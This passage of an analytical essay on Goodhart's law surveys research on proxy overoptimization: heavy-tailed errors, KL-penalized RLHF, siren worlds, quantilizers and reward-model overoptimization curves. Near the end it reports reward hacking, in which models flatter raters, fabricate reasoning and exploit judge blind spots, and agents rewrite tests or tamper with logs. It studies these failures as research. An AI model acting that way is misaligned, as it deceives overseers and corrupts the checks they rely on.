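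The proxy can also fail among the highest-scoring states without any change of regime. Suppose the proxy is true value plus an independent error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution has very light tails.

For example, suppose 1 percent of states are good and worth 2, and the rest are worth 0. The table shows the share of states scoring at least *c* that are good, for three kinds of error: a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error that exceeds *x* with probability e^−*x*, and a power-law error that is always at least 1 and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

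| Threshold *c* | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 7% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 7% | 1.1% |

To score 100, a bad state needs an error of 100 and a good state needs an error of 98. With normal errors, an error of at least 98 is about 10^86 times as likely as one of at least 100, so a score of 100 is overwhelming evidence of a good state. With power-law errors, an error of at least 98 is only 6 percent more likely, so the score is almost no evidence of a good state.

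As the threshold rises, the last column returns to the base rate of 1 percent. If 90 percent of states had been good, it would have returned to 90 percent. Independent heavy-tailed error makes the proxy useless among the highest-scoring states, but it does not make those states worse than a random state. Such error is therefore one answer to Carlsmith's question of when and why a slightly wrong value function stops tracking the true one.

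El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful. When true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the average true value of the selected states first rises with selection, then falls back to the average of all states. While it falls, the correlation among the top scorers is negative.

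The negative correlation arises because, with power-law errors, states that need a larger error to pass the threshold land further past it on average. For the error distribution in the table, errors above *x* average 1.5*x*. Bad states need an error above 100 to pass a threshold of 100, so those that pass score 150 on average, while good states need an error above only 98 and average 2 + 1.5 × 98 = 149.

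The tail of true value also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if true value and error both follow power laws and true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among top scorers approaches 1, so the highest-scoring states are extraordinarily good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, the fat tails of value make mostly-great futures rare. They would also make the best futures easier to find with an imperfect proxy, as long as the proxy's errors have thinner tails than value does.

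### What Kwa and colleagues prove

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the contrast in the table. The proxy is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is true value and *X* is the error, and the paper studies how the average of *V* among states with *U* ≥ *t* behaves as *t* grows without limit.

In the heavy-tailed theorem, *V* and *X* are independent and *V* has a finite average. The error *X* must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large number about twice as often as a single error does, because a huge sum nearly always contains one huge error. The tail of *V* must also be lighter than the tail of *X* by a sufficient margin. Under these conditions, the average of *V* among high-scoring states approaches its average over all states as the score threshold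 rises.

The light-tailed theorem also assumes that *V* and *X* are independent. It requires that *V* have a finite average but no upper limit, and that the probability of the error exceeding *t* + 1, divided by the probability of it exceeding *t*, fall to zero as *t* grows. The average of *V* among the high scorers then grows without limit. Normal errors meet the condition on this ratio, but exponential errors don't because their ratio stays at about 0.37, which is why the middle column of the table stays constant.

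In the heavy-tailed outcome, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", optimization achieves nothing, so the selected answers are on average only as good as those from the base distribution. They are worthless if the base distribution is worthless, but if it is the ordinary output of a helpful assistant, they are, on average, ordinary helpful answers.

### A penalty for leaving the base distribution

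Their main concern is a common way of training language models. Developers start with a base model, train a reward model on human judgments, and then train the language model to earn a high reward. To keep it in the region where the reward model is reliable, they subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model. For a new distribution *P* and a base distribution *Q*, the KL divergence is

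sum over outcomes of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*)

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as *P* favors outcomes that *Q* makes rare. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some distribution has an average reward as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as small as anyone likes. The construction is simple:

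1. Choose a very high reward *t*.
2. Raise the total probability of outcomes with rewards above *t* to *c*/*t*, for some fixed number *c*, and scale all the others down slightly.
3. The favored outcomes are each worth more than *t*, so they add at least *c* to the average.
4. The divergence is at most roughly (*c*/*t*) × log(1/*q*), where *q* is the original probability of a reward above *t*. Under a heavy tail, log(1/*q*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* rises.

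Suppose the reward follows the power law in the table, with an average of 1.5. Rewards above a million have a probability of 10^−18. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 lifts the average reward to about 16.5, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of only 0.0003 nats. If the reward had been exponential with an average of 1, lifting the average to 16 would have required a divergence of at least 12 nats. In general, when the reward has light tails, a limit on the divergence limits the gain, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

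A further theorem extends the result to language models, assuming that each step appends a chosen word or word fragment to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. If true value has light tails and errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while their true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's. Such a model would behave almost exactly like the base model, but about once in 100,000 answers it would produce a text whose reward vastly exceeds its true value. Neither result requires the error to be independent of true value.

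These theorems show that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not think training would necessarily find them. With a fixed penalty, they think reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which may allow true value to grow too. They are more pessimistic when developers hold the divergence near a target. Once the reward is large, a model that cannot move further from the base can gain more by making its rare overrated texts more extreme than by improving its usual answers.

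For light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, they prove that the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens to zero. The theorem assumes that a best policy exists at every penalty strength. This holds for normal errors, but with exponential errors and a weak enough penalty, no best policy exists because the score can increase without limit.

The problem with the penalty is partly due to how KL divergence counts rare events. The earlier guarantee for correlated proxies depends on χ² instead, which treats the same shift very differently. Raising a probability from 10^−18 to 10^−5 gives a √χ² of about 10,000. If the proxy's variance is finite, its average can rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so no policy can get a large reward while √χ² stays near zero.

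### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or word fragments), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

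Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would rate as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for Llama's texts, but the probability of Llama writing it was only about e^−1340. A model that produced this string 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

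This is evidence that the errors of these reward models were light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error would normally make the reward heavy-tailed too. But 16,000 samples give almost no information about texts rarer than one in 5,000, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. The models are also small and several years old, so the result may not carry over to the reward models developers use now.

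If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem for independent errors implies that more optimization should keep improving true quality, but Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on true value, though they allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors.

### When errors depend on true value

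A small change to the assumptions can undo the good result. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which true value is normal with standard deviation 1. States worth between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other states have no error. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. But a score of 10 is far easier to reach through error than through true value, so nearly all states that score that high are worth between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of high-scoring states approaches 0 as the score rises. It actually approaches 1, because states near the top of that range need the least error to reach a high score, but it still levels off.

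El-Mhamdi and Hoang build a much worse case. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, so checking its mean or variance at any level would reveal nothing wrong. But the worse the state, the heavier the tail of its error. Stricter selection on the proxy increasingly favors states with heavier-tailed errors, so the average true value of the selected states falls without limit.

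Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes as the threshold on the proxy rises:

- No Goodhart: the proxy stays correlated with true value among the high scorers, and their average true value rises to its maximum.
- Benign Goodhart: the correlation fades to zero, but average true value still rises to its maximum.
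- Weak Goodhart: average true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- Strong Goodhart: average true value falls to its minimum.

They first suppose that true value and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, and that true value varies more than the error does. Among states that score above a high threshold *m*, true value then averages about

*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

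With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and no dependence, this is 0.8*m*. If the covariance is 0.4, it falls to 0.68*m*, because high scores contain more error. If the covariance is −0.4, it rises to 1.33*m*, because good states tend to be underrated. In all three cases the outcome is benign because true value grows without limit as *m* increases, even though its correlation with the proxy fades among high scorers.

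This result is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on joint normality, which rules out any change of regime. The quantity *a* + *c* is the covariance between the proxy and true value, so the formula predicts that average true value rises with the score whenever the proxy correlates positively with true value. In a joint normal distribution, average true value follows a single straight line as the score goes from the ordinary range to the furthest extreme. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the errors are normal at each level of true value but not jointly normal with it, and the benign result fails.

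Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case gives strong Goodhart. True value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0, the error follows a power law, and low-value states tend to have the large errors. Suppose errors are at least 1 and exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*². Then true value averages about 0.0001 among states that score above 100. More than 99.9 percent of these states are worth less than 0.001, compared with one in a thousand of all states.

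Here most of the highest-scoring states are bad even though most states are not, which can never happen with independent error. Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that lighter tails make the outcome worse in this example. If errors exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³ instead, the average true value of states scoring above 100 is about one millionth. Large errors are then rarer, and only states of even lower value produce them.

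Whether a real proxy's errors have this pattern is an empirical question. The pattern is plausible when the search can reach states that interfere with the evaluation, since a state that fools the evaluator can score well without having any true value. It is less plausible in a drug trial, because a drug being bad does not make its measurements more erratic.

### Siren worlds

Armstrong (2014) gives the best-known informal version of this argument in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He imagines a malicious superintelligence whose only power is to design future worlds for people to inspect and approve. It would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides horrors at a level of detail that no inspector reaches. Even clever inspection criteria are far simpler than a universe, so they leave room to hide a great deal.

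If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search for the world that best passes inspection can find one even if no superintelligence designed it. Armstrong allows that truly good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world needs both its horrors and the machinery to conceal them. He worries more about "marketing worlds", which have no hidden malice but are optimized to seem good. To show why these would beat good worlds, he imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest rating from an outside observer. One looks after free and happy people. The other controls puppets that can display any emotion on demand, so it will surely get the better rating.

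A commenter took the essay to claim that worlds that meet people's stated criteria but fail some vital unstated one outnumber the worlds that meet both. The commenter wrote that proving this would require showing that any list of criteria leaves out something important, and that most worlds meeting the list lack the missing thing. The commenter accepted the first part but doubted that the second could be true in general. Armstrong replied that it was "not a question of outnumbering", because siren and marketing worlds are rare but score higher than the rest. He thinks a world chosen at random from those that pass a reasonable bar will probably be good, while the top-ranked world will probably be a marketing world.

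In the discussion, he gave an example in which one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. Someone who draws 10^102 worlds at random and takes the highest-rated will almost certainly find an acceptable one, and has about one chance in 10^18 of drawing a siren or marketing world. Someone who draws 10^121 will almost certainly end up with a siren or marketing world. Any single draw is equally likely to be a siren in both cases, as another commenter objected, but the searcher keeps the highest-rated world in the batch, so one siren among the draws is enough to give a bad result.

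The same commenter had a stronger objection. The top-rated world is probably not the truly best one, but it does not follow that it is worse than a random acceptable world. If ratings above the bar are unrelated to true value, the top-rated world is as good on average as any other that passes. If they still carry some information, it is better. Armstrong needs the relation to turn negative near the top. He replied that the world with the most bananas probably has no apples, because growing either takes resources away from the other, which is the mechanism of the subset proxy.

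Another participant offered a different reason. The closer a world is to perfect, the harder it becomes to improve, but exploiting a bias in the inspector's judgment stays about as easy. Past some point, exploiting that bias becomes the easiest way to raise the rating. This seems to me the most convincing argument in the exchange, though it applies better to a search that builds worlds to specification than to one that draws them at random.

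The objector also noticed that Armstrong's advice to choose at random among acceptable worlds could depend on an unstated base distribution. If "at random" means in proportion to how likely each world is to come about, people's own values influence the choice, because people act to bring about worlds they like. Armstrong's suggestion for a safer search depends on this influence. He proposes comparing only the roughly 33 million futures that result from 25 real yes-or-no decisions. A set this small is unlikely to contain a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions hands control to an AI that optimizes for passing inspection.

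The commenter who restated the essay suggested searching with only half of the criteria people can state and recording how often the resulting worlds meet the other half. This would estimate *R* for criteria that people know they have, but not for those they have never thought to write down, which are the ones Armstrong has in mind.

### The top state and a random high scorer

Armstrong's reply depends on the difference between the share of bad states above a threshold and the quality of the single highest-scoring state. Kwa and colleagues note that selecting on *U* ≥ *t* could model an agent that takes a random acceptable action. Their theorems about high scorers therefore describe such an agent directly, whereas a maximizer takes the highest-scoring state.

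The share of high-scoring states that are bad does not determine whether a maximizer picks a bad one. In the example with a million good states among 10^12, 99 percent of the high scorers are bad. But if the hundred million bad ones all score between 0.90 and 0.95 and one good state scores 0.96, a maximizer picks the good state. The reverse happened at the railway junction, where nearly all the high-scoring outcomes were safe but the crash scored highest.

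The share of bad states does predict what a maximizer will pick if every state in the high-scoring group is equally likely to score highest. In the first example, the maximizer then has a 99 percent chance of picking a bad state. An agent that samples *N* states and takes the best is an intermediate case. Its pick resembles a state from the top 1/*N* of the base distribution, so the theorems about rising thresholds are a fair guide to what happens as *N* grows. They apply poorly to an optimizer that searches systematically or constructs its options, because it can reach states that the base distribution would almost never produce.

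A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how bad the highest-scoring state can be even when the proxy correlates well with the true goal. Each of 100,000 simulated algorithms recommends content to a user, asks whether the user wants more or less of some quality, and adjusts by a step size that varies between algorithms. The user's stated taste drifts toward whatever the algorithm has already shown. A test scores the algorithms on how well they satisfy the user, but it assumes that users hold to their original tastes ten times as firmly as they really do. Test scores and true satisfaction correlate at 0.8. The algorithm with the highest test score, 61,099, has a true score of 986, while the highest true score is 56,539.

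## How much optimization does it take, and how often does it do harm?

Real agents search for a limited time among limited options, so a proxy that would be disastrous if perfectly maximized may be useful to a weaker optimizer. Anyone who claims that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster therefore has to say how much optimization that takes and whether the amount is the same for every goal.

### The order of "every" and "some"

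Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme" would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They call it a weak claim because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimization, and they contrast it with a quantitative claim about how much optimization it would take for each goal to cause extinction.

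A goal's danger level is the smallest amount of optimization at which pursuing that goal is disastrous. The weak claim is that nearly every goal has a danger level. The strong claim is that a single amount of optimization is dangerous for nearly all goals. With a finite list of goals, the weak claim implies the strong one, because the highest danger level on the list is enough for every goal that has one. But if 999 goals become dangerous once an agent compares a million plans, and one more only after 10^100 plans, the level that is dangerous for all thousand is 10^100. Nobody will ever reach that level, and the one that matters in practice is a million. With an infinite list, the strong claim can be false even when the weak one is true. If goal number *n* becomes dangerous at *n* plans, every goal is dangerous eventually, but any given level is dangerous for only a finite number of them.

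A forecaster needs to know what share of goals is dangerous at each level of optimization. The weak claim implies that this share approaches 1 as optimization grows without limit, but it doesn't imply any particular rate.

Even the weak kind of claim can fail when "dangerous" means only "worse than the starting point". In the example of happiness and beauty, suppose the proxies are (1 + *d*)*x* + (1 − *d*)*y* and the world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. Unlimited optimization leaves the world below 6 only if *d* is above 0.6 or below −0.6. If every *d* between −1 and 1 is equally likely, 40 percent of the proxies eventually make the world worse, and the other 60 percent leave it above 6 no matter how much they are optimized.

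Optimizing a proxy for a single goal can pass through three levels. At the peak, true value is as high as optimizing the proxy can raise it, and further optimization lowers it. At break-even, true value has fallen back to where it was before optimization. The third level, disaster, may come after that or never. Designers who notice when they pass the peak have some warning before break-even, unless true value falls all at once.

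### Which models could settle the question

Kovarik and colleagues avoid defining their hypothesis formally. They ask instead what a model would need before it could test the usual argument for it. That argument has four steps:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An agent with a wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
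3. Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings.
4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent. It can act through people, build tools or successors, dismantle the restrictions, or do something its designers did not foresee.

Each step places a requirement on the model. "Human" and "harm" cannot be basic ingredients, so a world with two actions labeled "help" and "harm" would not qualify. The agent must be able to modify nearly everything, some outcomes must represent extinction, and the world must offer at least one of the ways around restrictions. Whatever the step, someone must also have tried to make the model resemble reality, and experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal. Since each requirement makes a model more complicated, Kovarik and colleagues suspect that formal evaluation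 may be extremely difficult. If the risk is real, current scientific methods might then be unable to detect the dynamics behind it.

The simple models used so far fail these conditions. At the railway junction, the crash is one of four labeled outcomes, and the agent can only set two switches. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty are basic quantities. Such models can still refute a general mathematical claim, since one counterexample is enough, and they can show which assumption produces a result. But they are poor evidence about how likely extinction is.

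### Would capable agents optimize that hard?

Carlsmith usually states value fragility as a claim about extreme optimization, but he has also considered whether milder optimization would be enough. A person who mildly promotes human welfare still makes very few paperclips, and a mild paperclip enthusiast makes little that people care about. But paperclips are far from human values, so he also considers goals that are closer together. One example is average and total utilitarianism, which disagree about whether to maximize the average or the sum of well-being. Another is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd versions of those concepts. Mild pursuit of such similar goals, or pursuit among a restricted set of options, tends to produce similar behavior, so Carlsmith thinks some extremity is needed for the behavior to diverge. He regards it as an open question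 how much is needed, and for which differences.

People usually expect extreme optimization because they think it comes with capability, so that a superintelligence with any goal will push the world very far toward that goal. Carlsmith thinks this may overlook other ways agents differ. A capable agent might not maximize a value function. It might care about how it acts as well as about outcomes, or care only about the near future. It might also get 99 percent of the value it could ever have from a small amount of resources, and so have little reason to fight for the rest of the galaxy.

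Carlsmith has not found a strong argument that a world with several powerful agents would be less extreme than a world with one, though many people expect this. Agents that can make binding agreements may do best by merging their goals and acting as one agent, and the merged goal could be just as bad as a single agent's goal for a person whose values it leaves out.

Carlsmith also raises an objection to milder optimization, that a less optimized world seems to be simply a worse one. This is correct if the agent is optimizing true value. If the agent is optimizing a proxy, a less optimized world scores worse on the proxy but may actually be better, so the amount of optimization must be chosen, like the dose of a medicine.

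### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise way to set the amount of optimization. A quantilizer ranks its possible actions by expected proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, such as the actions a person in the same position might take. It imitates the person if *q* is 1 and becomes a maximizer as *q* approaches 0.

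The quantilizer's advantage is that it guarantees a limit on expected harm without needing to know which actions are harmful. It discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and scales up the probability of what remains, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Expected harm therefore grows by at most a factor of 1/*q*, by the same reasoning as the earlier bound on average error, with *C* equal to 1/*q*.

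According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes at most 100 times the expected harm of relying on the base distribution. If people in the same position cause a disaster once in a million choices, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000.

A quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score of any rule with the same guarantee. If a rule made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does, the guarantee would fail when only that action caused harm. An action with probability *p* under the base distribution can therefore have probability at most *p*/*q*. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score within these limits by giving actions their maximum probability, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities sum to 1.

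The guarantee is weakest in the railway junction example. The base distribution is the same as before, with 90 percent straight runs and 0.1 percent crashes, and the faulty proxy ranks the crash first and the straight run second.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of a crash | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.864 |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 0.899 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.891 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.810 |
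| 0.001 or less | 100% | 0 |

Because the crash has the highest score, its probability grows by the full factor of 1/*q*. Performance peaks near *q* = 0.9, where the quantilizer avoids the needless turns and has hardly increased the risk. At about *q* = 0.025 it does only as well as imitating the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer does worse.

### What quantilizers cannot do

The guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of the harm in the base distribution. If people cause a disaster once in a hundred choices, a bound of 100 times that rate rules nothing out. The bound also limits good actions. If a person would think of a brilliant plan once in 10^12 tries, the 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10^10 chance of choosing it. MIRI illustrates the benefit with a system for curing cancer that could lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease. The quantilizer will rarely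 do that if it is very unlikely under the base distribution, but it will also rarely choose a cure that is equally unlikely.

Repeated choices are a second difficulty, which MIRI's announcement mentions as an open problem. Suppose an agent quantilizes each day's decision separately with *q* = 0.1, and some harm occurs exactly when ten decisions in a row fall in the top tenth of the base distribution. The harm would occur in one of every 10^10 ten-day periods under the base distribution, but in every ten-day period under the quantilizer.

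Quantilizing whole ten-day plans restores the bound, since the harm can then be at most ten times as likely, but it gives up much of the benefit. If each day's proxy score is an independent standard normal variable, quantilizing day by day gives an average ten-day total of about 17.5, while quantilizing the whole plan gives about 5.5.

Taylor's bound also applies only to harms, not to benefits that the proxy misses. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of harm through side effects that the proxy ignores, and the other half do 100 units of good, so the base distribution breaks even on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half, for an average loss of 100. Expected harm doubles from 50 to 100, which is the most the bound allows, but the good that had offset the harm is lost. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in cases like this, where ordinary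 actions often have very high or very low value.

An older worry about agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if building a maximizer is rare in its base distribution. That condition may not hold for an agent that imitates software engineers, who often build optimizers.

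### A weak push toward a poor goal

Marklund and colleagues show that a poor proxy can be better than none if the agent pursues it weakly enough. Their lower bound on information, measured in billions of bits with the figures used earlier, applies to an agent that optimizes without restraint. They then consider an agent that chooses a distribution *P* over policies to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

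where *P*₀ is a base distribution, KL is the divergence from it, and λ is the optimization pressure. The base distribution picks evenly among the policies that do best on average for someone who knows nothing about the environment or about human preferences.

They prove that for any limit on information, however tight, there is some proxy within the limit and some pressure λ at which the agent does better on average than an uninformed policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

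The reason is easiest to see at low optimization pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's base probability by *e* raised to the power λ × (its proxy reward) and then rescales. For small λ, true value changes by about λ times the covariance between proxy and true reward under the base distribution. Even a proxy that carries little information about what people value can have a positive covariance, in which case light optimization helps. A proxy with a negative covariance does harm even under light optimization, so the theorem does not cover every poor proxy.

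The covariance is positive at the junction when its usual base distribution replaces *P*₀. Average true value is 0.864 at λ = 0, peaks at about 0.896 near λ = 11, returns to 0.864 at about λ = 36, and falls to 0.035 at λ = 100. A crash and a straight run become equally likely at about λ = 68.

If the crash were a million times rarer in the base distribution, that last figure would be 206 instead of 68. Making a high-scoring disaster rarer therefore delays it, but the amount of this kind of pressure needed to reach it grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. In other settings, no level of optimization may be harmful. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* analyzes one such case, in which the proxy's error is independent of true value and has sufficiently light tails.

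The theorem guarantees that a useful level of optimization pressure exists, but not that anyone can find it. Someone who knows only the proxy cannot tell where the true value peaks, because the proxy score keeps rising past that point.

### How often true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues sampled thousands of small artificial worlds to find out how common the rise and fall is (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Some were boards on which an agent moves from square to square, sometimes beside a cliff it can slip over. Others had random connections between states or branched like trees. The largest had 512 states.

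In each world they drew a true reward function at random, drew another function in the same way, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They also set a random share of the reward values to zero. Then they optimized each proxy at a range of pressures, from nearly random behavior to nearly perfect play, and recorded the true reward. They weakened the optimizer in two ways, and the choice between them made little difference.

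In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the wrong reward increased. Karwowski and colleagues call this effect common, though not universal. In the other roughly four-fifths of cases, full optimization did not reduce true reward below an earlier peak.

The 19.3 percent figure includes any fall from the peak, however small, and small falls were the most common. It does not measure how often agents went past break-even or reached the worst available result.

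The share also depends on how the proxies are sampled. If the true reward and the other random function are at right angles, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to be roughly true in large worlds, a half-and-half blend is 45 degrees from the true reward, while a proxy that is one tenth random is only about 6 degrees away. If the ten proxies are spread evenly between the two functions, about half are more than 45 degrees off, and few people would call those slightly wrong. Larger angles went with larger falls and earlier peaks, so the share among nearly correct proxies is presumably lower. On the other hand, the errors at different states are unrelated, and no sampled proxy has the structure of a human mistake, such as a forgotten concern.

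Pan and colleagues designed nine proxies to resemble such mistakes, and for five of them true reward fell as agents became more capable. The two figures do not conflict, because one comes from random blends and the other from errors researchers thought worth testing.

The share also depends on the mix of worlds, and about a third of the cases came from worlds with random connections. In a separate set of random worlds, the number of states had no significant effect on how far true reward fell, which is some reason to expect the same pattern in larger worlds of this kind. But in all of these worlds the agent can only move around. It cannot alter the reward, build anything or interfere with anyone, so the experiments do not meet Kovarik and colleagues' conditions and provide no estimate of catastrophic risk.

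### Why the proxy turns harmful at a wall

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function is a direction in space, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. If the proxy and true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, true reward rises as the optimizer moves through the solid in the direction of the proxy. When the optimizer hits a face, it slides along that face in a direction that still increases the proxy, and this direction may lower true reward.

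A warehouse robot is a two-dimensional example. It has 300 minutes a day, and it takes one minute to sort a parcel and two to deliver one. Customers care only about deliveries, but the proxy counts parcels sorted plus parcels delivered, which puts it 45 degrees away from what customers want. The robot increases sorting and deliveries equally until it runs out of time, at 100 parcels sorted and 100 delivered. After that it can raise the proxy only by giving up deliveries, and it ends with 300 parcels sorted and none delivered.

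If sorting instead takes two minutes and delivering takes one, the robot again reaches 100 and 100, but it then gives up sorting and ends with 300 deliveries, the best possible result. The proxy and its angle from the true objective are the same in both warehouses, and only the location of the wall differs.

Their stopping rule protects against the harmful case if designers know that the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most θ. The optimizer stops when its gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain it would make by moving straight in the proxy's direction. Past that point, continuing would lower the reward under some function within θ of the proxy, and that function could be the true one.

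In both warehouses, the robot earns about 0.32 times the full rate as it slides along the wall. With θ at 45 degrees, sin θ is 0.71, so the rule stops the robot at 100 deliveries. This prevents the collapse to zero in one warehouse and the rise to 300 in the other. The rule would let the robot continue only if the designers knew that the angle was less than about 18 degrees.

In the experiments the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of true reward on average, depending on the type of world. The losses were largest in the world with a cliff and tended to be smaller when θ was small. If the true angle is larger than the designers think, the protection can disappear. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by paying for some expert judgments of true reward, and refining the proxy whenever the rule would otherwise stop.

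### Curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments are the classic measurements of this kind on language models. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the result with the large model. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. When they generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the change in quality followed

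*d*(α − β*d*)

and when they used reinforcement learning it followed

*d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With the first formula, quality returns to its starting level at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the divergence. With the second, it returns at 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. If quality peaked when the system kept the best of 100 answers, break-even would not come until it kept the best of about 5 million. As Karwowski and colleagues summarize the results, the fall is gentler for larger reward models and for those trained on more data.

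These curves describe a fixed judge that reads finished text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider range of failures. Some models exploit surface features that raters like, such as length or flattery. Others invent reasoning to support an answer they reached by a shortcut, or exploit the blind spots of the model that judges them. Agents that use tools may rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs. These actions change the measurement itself, so a curve fitted while the tests were intact may not predict what happens afterward.

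Many developers now also train models on pass-or-fail checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Wang and colleagues point out that such a check can give the same score to faithful reasoning and to a fabricated argument. More optimization cannot raise the score of an answer that already passes, so the amount of harm depends on how the model passes. If a model solves a task honestly in 20 percent of its attempts and passes by tampering in 1 percent, about 95 percent of its passing attempts are honest. If it solves a harder task honestly in only 0.1 percent of attempts and still tampers in 1 percent, only about 9 percent of its passing attempts are honest. The check and the strength of selection are the same in both cases, so the difficulty of the task decides whether most high-scoring attempts are bad.

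Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of compressing complex human aims into a simple score and then optimizing it. The warehouse with quick deliveries is a small counterexample, since its proxy is crude and optimizing it still gives the best result. Their account is more convincing as an explanation of why hacking gets worse as models gain ways to reach a high score. It does not supply a frequency like the 19.3 percent, which would require a distribution over the proxies that developers might train. Developers choose a few proxies and repair them when problems appear, rather than drawing them at random.

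Marklund and colleagues observe that most published examples of reward hacking are benign. This is good evidence about systems with limited power but weaker evidence about more capable ones, because the same flaw does more damage when an agent can act more widely.

### Setting a limit without knowing the peak

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance where further optimization becomes harmful. They argue that badly written objectives are only one source of the gap between intention and behavior. Even a perfect objective produces an imperfect model, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and training stops short of the best solution. They think this gap plausibly leads by default to strong Goodhart, where true value falls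 as the proxy rises, because milder outcomes occur only under narrow conditions.

"Narrow" is also a counting claim, and it needs a measure. Most outcomes in Karwowski and colleagues' sample were the milder ones, so the default depends on which gaps and worlds are typical. This does not refute Maier and colleagues, who are concerned with powerful agents that resist correction.

If people don't know the point at which optimization becomes harmful, they can't tell whether a given limit is below it. The limit has to be based on some other quantity that they can estimate. For the stopping rule, that is the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and for a quantilizer, it is the rate of harm in the base distribution.

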